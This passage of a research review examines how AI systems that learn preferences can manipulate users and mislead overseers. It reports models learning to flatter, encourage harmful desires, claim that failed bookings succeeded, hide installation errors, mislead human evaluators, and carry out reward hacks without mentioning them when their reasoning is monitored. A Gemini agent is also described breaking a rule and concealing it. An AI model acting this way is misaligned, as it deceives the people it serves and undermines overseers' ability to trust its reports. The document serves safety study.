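A recommender that knew both people's tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish 77% of its videos, but the average value to them was about −2.4. One that always chose the video the person would most enjoy got people to finish only 46%, but the average value to them was about +3. A recommender that started out knowing only people's tastes did less harm at first, then more as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched.

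Gorman and Armstrong conclude that systems should learn people's values directly instead of learning their biases and inferring their values from behaviour. This is sensible where possible, but any inference from behaviour needs some assumption about biases. The simulation also suggests that a system's objective matters more than its knowledge. The recommender that benefited people was omniscient too, and it did no harm because its objective was to choose what they would enjoy. Knowledge of someone's weaknesses is most dangerous in a system whose objective is still partly wrong, as it usually is while the system is learning.

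### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on people's approval makes it manipulative. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is small, had already been through safety training, and is now well out of date. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards highly rated answers and away from poorly rated ones.

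| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful desire, such as a temptation to take drugs | Encourage it |
| Advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, which the booking tool fails to buy | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
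| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model came close to changing preferences only in the advice setting, because users there start undecided. It mostly encouraged what users already wanted or believed in the therapy and politics settings. In the booking setting, it hid an error. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, since its users enjoy the harmful action if they try it and may then give higher ratings.

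In a further test of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised the vulnerable users from their background information, even when that information did not describe them as gullible. An evaluator would have to sample enough users to find the vulnerable 2%, because most conversations would look fine.

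The researchers tried two kinds of safeguards, and both sometimes backfired:

- They mixed in ordinary safety training, which made up as much as 75% of the data. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. The model therefore looked safer than it was.
- They had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

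Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Training that looked up to ten steps ahead was too unstable to produce much more harm than training over one or two. The study shows that rewarding approval can undo a model's safety training, but because it had no real users, it doesn't measure how many people would reward manipulation.

### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of this problem reached real users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o on 25 April made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

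Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and that the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but users responded well in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by giving them to different groups. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that this response persuaded OpenAI to release the update.

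This evidence from a deployed product supports the main finding of Williams and colleagues, although it rests on OpenAI's own diagnosis. A few days was also too short to tell whether anyone's preferences had changed. People noticed the flattery because it was obvious and affected everyone, so public complaints might not reveal a model that targeted a small group.

### Signs of lost control in real conversations

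Sharma and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, looked for subtler problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude to classify the conversations so nobody had to read them. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values.

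Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was severe potential to distort beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed someone's delusion that they were under surveillance. This appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), which would be 76,000 cases a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer still. However, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

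Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, beyond the potential for it. They found signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The second group included people who sent messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people don't always return to tell a chatbot that they regret its advice. The classifier is also imprecise. Over 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so some cases it labeled severe may have been moderate, and some it labeled moderate may have been severe.

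Value judgments are the category most relevant to preference manipulation. The study found no confirmed distortion of these in the week's conversations, but it examined each conversation separately, and a gradual change in someone's values might appear only over months.

### Experiments on persuasion

Randomised experiments give more direct evidence that AI can change people's views. In one by Jakesch and others, which Tomašev and colleagues cite, people wrote with help from a language model that promoted an opinion, and their own views on policy issues shifted measurably. This suggests that an assistant can influence people while helping them with a task.

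Tastes differ from views on policy, and a feed can change someone's tastes through what it repeatedly shows them, without presenting an argument. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. For example, the average shifts by 1 point if 2% of people shift by 50 points and the rest don't shift at all.

Open persuasion can be permissible even when its effect is large. Tomašev and colleagues also cite research by Costello and others in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. A chatbot that did this to Bob, a conspiracy theorist, would be changing him against his current wishes. But if it told him what it was doing and gave him accurate reasons he could check and reject, he would have much less to object to than if it secretly changed his feed.

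### Does approval show consent?

It may seem presumptuous to call a system's influence on people manipulation if they like it. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgments and actions. The researchers accept that the ratings could reflect a real desire to defer to someone else, and they don't think deferring is bad in itself.

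However, when there were signs that someone had actually acted or made value judgments against their own values, the conversations received fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, often because the person had come to regret what they did or judged. Conversations with signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief still received more than average, presumably because the person didn't know it was false. Approval therefore seems to depend on whether people have noticed the harm. The comparison is imperfect because people chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different response.

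A high rating also comes after the person has been influenced. Bob the conspiracy theorist would give his feed a thumbs-up, but that is not evidence that he agreed to become one. To consent, he would have had to understand what the feed was likely to do to him and accept it beforehand, while he was still free to refuse.

Developers don't have to train a model directly on people's short-term approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering responses, and selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. This didn't substantially change the share of disempowering answers, whereas selecting by raw ratings might increase it.

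### The worry about paternalism

If the person's approval isn't enough, someone else may decide what is good for them. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI could disempower people by replacing their value judgments with its own, even if its intentions are good. A trainer that keeps nudging Diana after she has asked it to stop may be right about exercise but still fail to respect her.

A system's stated concern for someone is also poor evidence that its influence on them is permissible. Williams and colleagues had a model from the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it answered, and the model almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being. The written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that.

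One way to reduce paternalism is to let people set the limits themselves. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it is following a rule Alice made, which is less paternalistic than imposing a diet it chose for her. But she may have changed her mind for good reasons, and a rule she can never withdraw would hold her to her earlier preference. When she makes the rule, she could also decide how she can cancel it, for example by confirming the change the next morning.

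### Governing how preferences form

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that designers govern how a system changes people's preferences, since they can't prevent such changes. Schools deliberately teach fairness and tolerance, and health services try to weaken the desire to smoke. Even asking about a preference can alter it. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die.

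Under their proposal, the system tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being over time, but only in ways that stay within certain limits. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. One limit applies to the conflict between these layers:

Σₜ γᵗ × (conflict between layers at time t) ≤ ε

Here γ can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the most conflict the designer will tolerate. A food system that encouraged nightly pizza for someone who values their health would add to the total conflict. Another constraint limits how much the person would regret the whole course of events, judged by their preferences at the end.

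These two limits alone would not protect Bob. Once he is a committed conspiracy theorist, his wants and values may agree perfectly, and he may regret nothing. The limit on regret has the same weakness as the final-reward standard, because the system can change the person who judges. Kanwal and Tran also call for preference changes to be well grounded in evidence and for bounds on manipulation. Protecting Bob would depend on these further requirements, so designers would still need a way to recognise manipulation.

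The proposal is a sketch and has not solved the problem of measurement. The system can't observe a person's well-being or the layers of their preferences directly and must infer them from the same behaviour that it influences. The proposal's main advantage over the eight standards is that it examines how preferences change. It also separates what the system does from how its designers present information and ask for feedback, so an auditor could examine the designers' choices as well as the model. Someone would still have to set ε, and a company that earns money from viewing time has a reason to set it too high.

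## Controlling what the person sees

A system can also earn better ratings by influencing what the person sees, even when the person's preferences stay the same and every rating is honest. People who use AI agents usually judge a log, a summary or a finished result, because following every step would take too long. The system can then earn good ratings by improving the part they see, regardless of how the rest of the work goes.

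### Hiding an error message

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a system that installs software while the person sees only a log. Working graphics drivers are worth 1 to the person. Once they are in place, the system can try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on a graphics card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The system can also suppress error messages, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure leaves no trace. The person dislikes hidden failures, so each one carries an extra penalty, r.

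| What happened | What the log shows | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA installed | Both successes | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −4 − r |
| System stopped after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 |

The last two logs are identical. If a person reading one thinks the probability of a hidden failure is h, they value the log at 1 − h(5 + r). A completely trusting person (h = 0) values it at 1, compared with −4 for a log with a visible error, although the hidden failure is actually worse. A hidden failure scores higher than a visible one until h reaches 5/(5 + r), which is 83% if r is 1.

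Standard RLHF assumes that the people comparing results saw everything, so it credits the value of the log to whatever really happened. With unlimited comparisons, training maximises how good the work looks to the person:

J_obs(π) = average, under policy π, of the return the person expects after seeing the log

The true objective, J(π), is the average of the actual return. The two can favour different policies, as they do when CUDA installs successfully half the time, r is 1 and h is 50%:

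| What the system does after installing the drivers | True value J | Apparent value J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and leaves errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore teaches the system to hide errors, even though this person thinks a silent log is as likely as not to hide a failure. When Lang and colleagues simulated the example, the system switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicted.

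### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The *overestimation error* for a course of events is the amount by which the person's expected return exceeds the true return, or 0 if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the expected return falls short of the true return, or 0 if it doesn't. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* compared with a reference policy if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. In the example, hiding errors produces an average overestimation of 1.5, while leaving them visible produces none. The definition doesn't require intent, and Lang and colleagues treat deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

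A policy shows *overjustification* if it reduces the person's underestimation but also the true return. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

A suspicious person can cause this in the software example. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the person is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which has a true return of 1, but the person estimates it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with errors visible has a true return of −2.5, which the person estimates correctly, so training favours it. The system then attempts an installation that will probably fail, in order to show that it isn't hiding a failure. A more trusting person wouldn't solve the problem, because they would teach the system to try CUDA and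 hide the errors. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the best policy.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur under the following conditions:

- Each situation always produces the same observation.
- The policy that RLHF selects has the highest possible J_obs but not the highest possible J.
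- The reference policy has the highest possible J but not the highest possible J_obs.

The reasoning is short. For any policy,

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the reference policy, so the left side is larger. Either overestimation has gone up, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation has gone down, which is overjustification, or both.

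The theorem doesn't show how large the failure will be, and it applies to a system that has fully optimised J_obs, which real training only approximates. It also assumes that people choose between logs according to the Boltzmann formula. Lang and colleagues accept that this assumption is false but consider it optimistic, because real evaluators could easily be worse.

### Modelling what the person believes

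A designer who knew what the person concluded from each log could build that knowledge into the learning method. Lang and colleagues tested this idea on simulated people in the CUDA example and in a second one, where the system may install NumPy, a Python library. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, but the system can prove that it succeeded by producing a long log that the person would rather not read.

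| Task and chance of success | Person's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the person's beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that it hides a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Leaves errors visible |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% that it hides a failure | Tries CUDA, errors visible | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% that NumPy is installed | Skips NumPy | Installs it normally | Installs it normally |
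| NumPy, 50% | 10% that NumPy is installed | Installs it with a long log | Installs it normally | Installs it normally |

In the third row, the standard method learns to do nothing because the person will probably assume that NumPy is there anyway.

Modelling the person's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the first row because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the system was suppressing errors. Success is really worth 10 either way. But if the person thinks the system was equally likely to be suppressing errors or not, their feedback is also consistent with values of 110 for success with errors suppressed and −90 for success with errors visible, which average 10. A system that learned those values would suppress errors. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck. No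 ambiguity remains in the NumPy example.

More comparisons can't remove this ambiguity, because a change to the return function never affects the person's choices if it averages to zero under their beliefs for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues give a case where some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the person's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return. The designer still has to find out those beliefs, which differ from person to person. People also don't hold beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them.

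### Interference by a system that shares the person's goals

An assistance game doesn't reward the system for looking good, so the system may reveal errors. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine where logging is off and CUDA installs successfully half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person should do nothing. If the system switches logging on first, the person can see whether the installation succeeded and run the experiment only if it did, which is worth 0.5 on average.

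Even a system that fully shares the person's goals can have reasons to keep information from them. Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation interference* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but would leave the person better informed. A person is better informed by one observation than by another if they could reconstruct the second from the first without any other knowledge, just as someone with a complete list can make a partial one by crossing out lines.

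One reason to interfere is to pass on information that only the system has. Suppose the person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the system can determine which of them work with the other software on the machine. If it can't send a message, the best it can do is delete the incompatible versions from the list. The person can then pick any remaining version without knowing that the system removed some.

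This incentive disappears if the system has no private information, or if it can tell the person everything it knows without any drawback. Emmons and colleagues doubt that real communication meets this standard, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. They also prove that there is always a best policy that avoids interference, if we judge the policy as a whole instead of its single actions. For example, a person who knows that the system deletes only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one.

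A system may also interfere to find out what the person wants. For example, someone might be choosing between two computers on a shared cluster, both built around ordinary processors (CPUs). They care a little about the processor's brand and a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs). The system will later have to choose machines for them, so it falsely displays one of the two as a GPU machine and watches which one they pick. Their choice now reveals the stronger preference, but if they pick the supposed GPU machine, they get a CPU machine.

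The system wouldn't need this trick if the person could tell it their preferences and it could tell the person what it knows. The person could also send a signal through the real choice, for example by picking the first machine if they prefer GPUs, but people are unlikely to agree on such a code. Emmons and colleagues say asking would be reasonable for a single decision but a nuisance before each of many decisions.

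Finally, less information can make a choice easier. In another example, a person must choose between two options for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The system can show them the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that says only which option is better. With the summary, the better option is worth 4 on average. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, the results are

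- summary: 4 × 0.982 = 3.93
- full manual: ½ × (1 × 0.731) + ½ × (7 × 0.999) = 3.86

The manual does worse because the person picks the wrong option 27% of the time when they know that little is at stake. Someone who always chose correctly would get 4 with either page, so the system would have no incentive to interfere. But for every finite β, Emmons and colleagues can construct a game in which the best system interferes for this reason, even though neither side has private information.

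In one simulation, a person chose one of five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The person could see the first number, and the system could see the second for some of the products. The system could also hide products from the person. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which in effect made the choice for them. As the person became more rational, hiding products destroyed more useful information. When the system had no private information, every additional product it hid made the result worse.

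### Why interference is not yet deception

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the system's policy can still form accurate probabilities. Someone who knows that the system sometimes hides things can allow for it. Interference leaves them less certain, but not systematically wrong.

The distinction is sound, but it depends on knowledge that users of real systems rarely have. Someone who takes the display of a GPU machine at face value has a false belief, and most people would say the system had deceived them. The same knowledge would have protected the person reading the installation log. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J for a perfect reasoner who knows the exact policy and how the environment works.

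Deleting the versions and deleting the error message also look the same to the person, who sees a shorter text in both cases. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems should disclose when they interfere and let people override the interference. This would help with a well-meaning system, but a system that gains by hiding its errors would also gain by not disclosing that it hid them, unless someone else can check.

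### Human evaluators after RLHF

These examples are too small to show whether ordinary RLHF makes models better at misleading real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

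The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. For the programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

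| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three setups, but the models barely became more accurate. After training on judgments of similar arguments, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance.

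The programmers checked the programs written after RLHF no less carefully, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But these programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, yet only the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's tests. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

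This is good evidence that the gap between J_obs and J can matter with real evaluators. But it is one study of two small, old models, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. The reward for programs also made failure likely, since a program could earn full marks by passing two easy tests. The percentages shouldn't be applied to current models.

In later work, systems conceal what they did as well as argue for wrong answers. One example is the simulated booking assistant that learned to report failed purchases as successes. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes another, in which a Gemini 3 agent built from an official tutorial received an unexpected response from a tool. The agent broke an explicit rule, although its written reasoning had identified a way to comply, and then hid the violation from the user. Its answer alone would have given no sign of the violation,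 which shows why developers want to read a model's reasoning. The post covers a single setup, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers more to observe. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a language model reading this reasoning can detect reward hacking far more effectively than one that sees only actions and outputs. Developers may then be tempted to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut.

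Google estimated the effect of training on a model's written reasoning by analysing an existing small run. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training:

- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent.
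- The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If hacks increased in proportion to the features in the solutions, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring only the wording would still have reported a large improvement.

Training on the reasoning can have the same effect as the −5 penalty for a visible installation failure, if a shortcut the model mentions scores worse than one it doesn't mention. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, so direct pressure on the reasoning most likely explains the drop. This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model, and other models may respond differently.

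### Measurement tampering and latent knowledge

Logs, test results and written reasoning are measurements of something the person can't see directly. *Measurement tampering* means making the measurements indicate a good outcome without bringing that outcome about. The kitchen robot that tapes a picture over its camera is a simple case. A second camera would help only until the robot learned to cover both. If every measurement looks right, the person can't tell whether the robot succeeded or tampered with all of them.

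The system may have the information that the person is missing. For instance, the software installer receives the error message that it keeps out of the log. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues named the problem of getting a system to report such information *eliciting latent knowledge*. Training the system to answer questions correctly, using cases where people can check the answers, doesn't distinguish a system that reports the information it has from one that reports what a person would believe, because both give the same answers in those cases. Their answers differ only when the person has been misled, and then the person can't tell which answer is correct.

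Lang and colleagues described this problem as unsolved in 2024. They add that even what a system honestly reports may need translating, because its internal concepts may not match the person's. As one partial remedy, they mention combining many low-effort evaluations with a few more demanding ones in which the evaluator sees everything.

Researchers have also tried to detect tampering from a model's internal activity. One such detector scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues adapted it to their own model, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF, and it did little better than chance. The pattern that Wu and Tang found in 2026 was much better at picking out attempts to rewrite the tests, but they could confirm each case by looking at the files. When nobody can confirm the tampering,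 researchers have no reliable labels for training a detector or measuring how often it is wrong.

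## What warranted trust is and how trust is measured

People who can't check what a system has done must still decide whether to rely on it. Some rely on automation inappropriately, which researchers call *misuse*, and others reject useful automation, which is called *disuse*. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* describes an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

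### Trust, reliance and confidence

To trust someone is to be willing to be vulnerable to what they do, believing that they will keep to some commitment. A widely used 1995 definition by Mayer and colleagues similarly describes trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party".

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because one can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out that many programmers use AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy.

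Confidence is an expectation that a person can have with nothing at stake. For example, an expert who inspects a diagnostic model may be confident in it without ever being diagnosed by it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) compares this expert to a teacher assessing students. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) adds that it depends on the task, since a nuclear analyst and a curious student need different things from the same language model.

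Many philosophers think that trust requires more than dependence. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier notes that she can't guard her stamp collection all the time, so she must sometimes leave it with others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that, for Baier, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. We depend on chairs without trusting them in this sense, so a chair that collapses can let its owner down but can't betray her as a friend who sold the stamps would. Baier adds in *Trust* that people who trust others give them discretionary powers over things that matter to them. Anyone who lets a system act on its own estimate of their preferences gives it such powers.

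Some philosophers conclude that nobody can trust an AI. Baltes and colleagues cite Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, who called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense. Jacovi and colleagues keep the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI systems and can feel betrayed by them. Another, more practical reason to go beyond mere reliance is that a system that learns preferences, unlike a chair, has an objective that can differ from what the person wants.

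Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. For the food-ordering system, ability means finding and ordering suitable meals. The nearest thing to benevolence is an objective that depends on how well the meals serve the person rather than how highly the person rates them. Integrity means keeping to principles the person accepts, such as reporting failed orders.

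Lee and See describe three ways trust can match or fail to match a system's capabilities. *Calibration* is how well the level of trust matches the level of capability. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. If the share of good meals falls from 90% to 50% and the person's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to particular functions. For example, someone might trust the system with the weekly shop but not with a diet for kidney disease.

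### Contracts and the causes of trust

Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in an AI always concerns a *contract*, an explicit or implicit commitment that the person expects the system to keep. They illustrate this with a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, no better than chance. Suppose an explanation shows that the model is more reliable for some groups of loan applicants than for others. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but a loan officer can now predict when it will be right. Saying "I trust this model" therefore means little unless the speaker specifies what they trust it to do and in which circumstances.

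Their account comes down to three definitions:

- A system is *trustworthy* to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person *trusts* the system to keep the contract if they believe it is trustworthy in this sense and accept vulnerability to its actions.
- That trust is *warranted* if trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's ability to keep the contract could change the trust.

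Suppose a company builds an accurate model with a polished interface. If people trust the model because of the interface, their trust is unwarranted, even if the model never fails. They would trust a worse model just as much if it had the same interface. Distrust can be warranted or unwarranted in the same way.

Warranted trust differs from trust held for good reasons. Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers call trust *justified* if it rests on good evidence and *well-grounded* if it matches what the trusted party is really like. Someone who relies on convincing but forged performance reports has justified trust that isn't well-grounded, while someone who trusts a reliable party on a lucky guess has well-grounded trust that isn't justified. The person who reads an installation log from which the system has deleted the errors is in much the same position as the reader of the forged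 reports, except that the system itself did the forging.

Jacovi and colleagues define trustworthiness as a capability because they hold that an AI has no real intent. That definition needs one change for the systems discussed here. The simulated booking assistant that reported failed purchases as successes was surely capable of reporting them accurately, so the definition should refer to a system's disposition, meaning what it actually does when it could also do something else.

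Warranted trust can have two sources. *Intrinsic* trust comes from the system's reasoning. The person has to understand how the system actually reaches its decisions, and that process has to match their idea of good reasoning. If a model judges a text partly by its number of commas, most people will trust it less once they know. A simple decision procedure isn't enough on its own, because a layperson may not know what good reasoning looks like for a specialist task.

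*Extrinsic* trust comes from the system's behaviour, which people may learn about from experts, records of its use or test sets. This is trust in the evaluation. For that trust to be warranted, the test cases must represent the cases that will arise later, conditions must not change much, and a good score must mean that the system can keep the contract. A system that keeps learning, and that may change the person it learns from, makes all three requirements harder to meet.

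### What a system that learns preferences promises

Unlike a calculator, a system that learns preferences has no obvious contract. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses several candidates. When someone who wants to eat better comes home tired and asks for pizza, the system would act differently depending on which contract it follows.

| Contract | What the food system does | Main difficulty |
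|---|---|---|
| Serve present wishes | Orders the pizza | The system can gain by changing the wishes |
| Serve considered wishes | Orders what the person would choose if well informed and after reflection | Nobody can observe these wishes, and they can change too |
| Keep to the norms of a good assistant | Perhaps mentions the person's plan, then lets them decide | Somebody has to settle the norms |

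Following people's present wishes may be good enough for a limited system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a learned reward function can work for decisions such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost. They doubt that it can guide an assistant that helps someone with everything for years. The ratings used to train the reward function are mostly judgments of a particular kind of success, such as how well a reply follows an instruction, and together they don't show what is good for the person overall.

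A system that serves a person's considered wishes, meaning what they would want if they knew more, can handle the simplest kind of preference change. If someone stops ordering a dish after learning how much salt it contains, the system can treat the later preference as better informed. But people's values also drift, change when they take up a new way of life, or adapt to an addictive environment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that in those cases the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones, so considered wishes don't settle which to serve. To average over the person's past, present and future selves, someone would have to decide how much each self counts.

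Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should meet the standards of its role. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what the person wants, or that a preference from one context applies in another. It doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard. It lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm others. The assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but only as information it needs to do the job well. They argue that developers already work this way, since they ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than whether the raters personally want it.

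The norms of a role have an advantage as a basis for trust. If an assistant invents a booking confirmation, an investigator doesn't need to know the user's preferences to establish that it broke its contract. The norm against manipulation is the weak point, because applying it requires a way to separate acceptable changes in a person's values from unacceptable ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to do this, and they leave the norms for society to negotiate.

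### Questionnaires and reliance rates

Researchers often measure trust without distinguishing it from trustworthiness. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences. They found that the field conflates the two, measuring trustworthiness by users' ratings and their agreement with a system alongside technical scores, with little theory to connect these measures. Thirty-four of the papers reported no explicit attempt to verify or validate their approach. Transparency appeared as an aspect of trustworthiness in 21 papers, but reliability and safety appeared in only three each. The review covers only papers from those conferences that use the word "trustworthiness", so it would miss research on reliability under other names.

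The simplest measure is a questionnaire in which people rate statements about a system on a scale. It records how trustworthy the system seems to them, but doesn't show whether they are right. Jacovi and colleagues argue that if people have nothing to lose from a wrong answer, or are already sure of the right one, asking whether they trust the system measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They examined seven collections of language tasks that researchers use to study explanations, and judged only two or three demanding and serious enough for a study of trust.

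A reliance rate measures how often people accept a system's output, without asking for their opinions. Baltes and colleagues criticise studies with co-authors from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Some of these studies treat a high acceptance rate for generated code as trust, but a programmer may accept code because of a deadline or because the code hardly matters.

A more basic problem is that the rate ignores *which* advice people accept. Suppose a system advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right in 80 of them. The user's first judgment is always the opposite of the advice, so either the system or the user is right. Ana and Ben each follow 80 pieces of advice. Ana follows the 80 correct ones, while Ben chooses his at random, so on average 16 of them are wrong.

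| User | Advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Ben | 80 | 16 | 68 |
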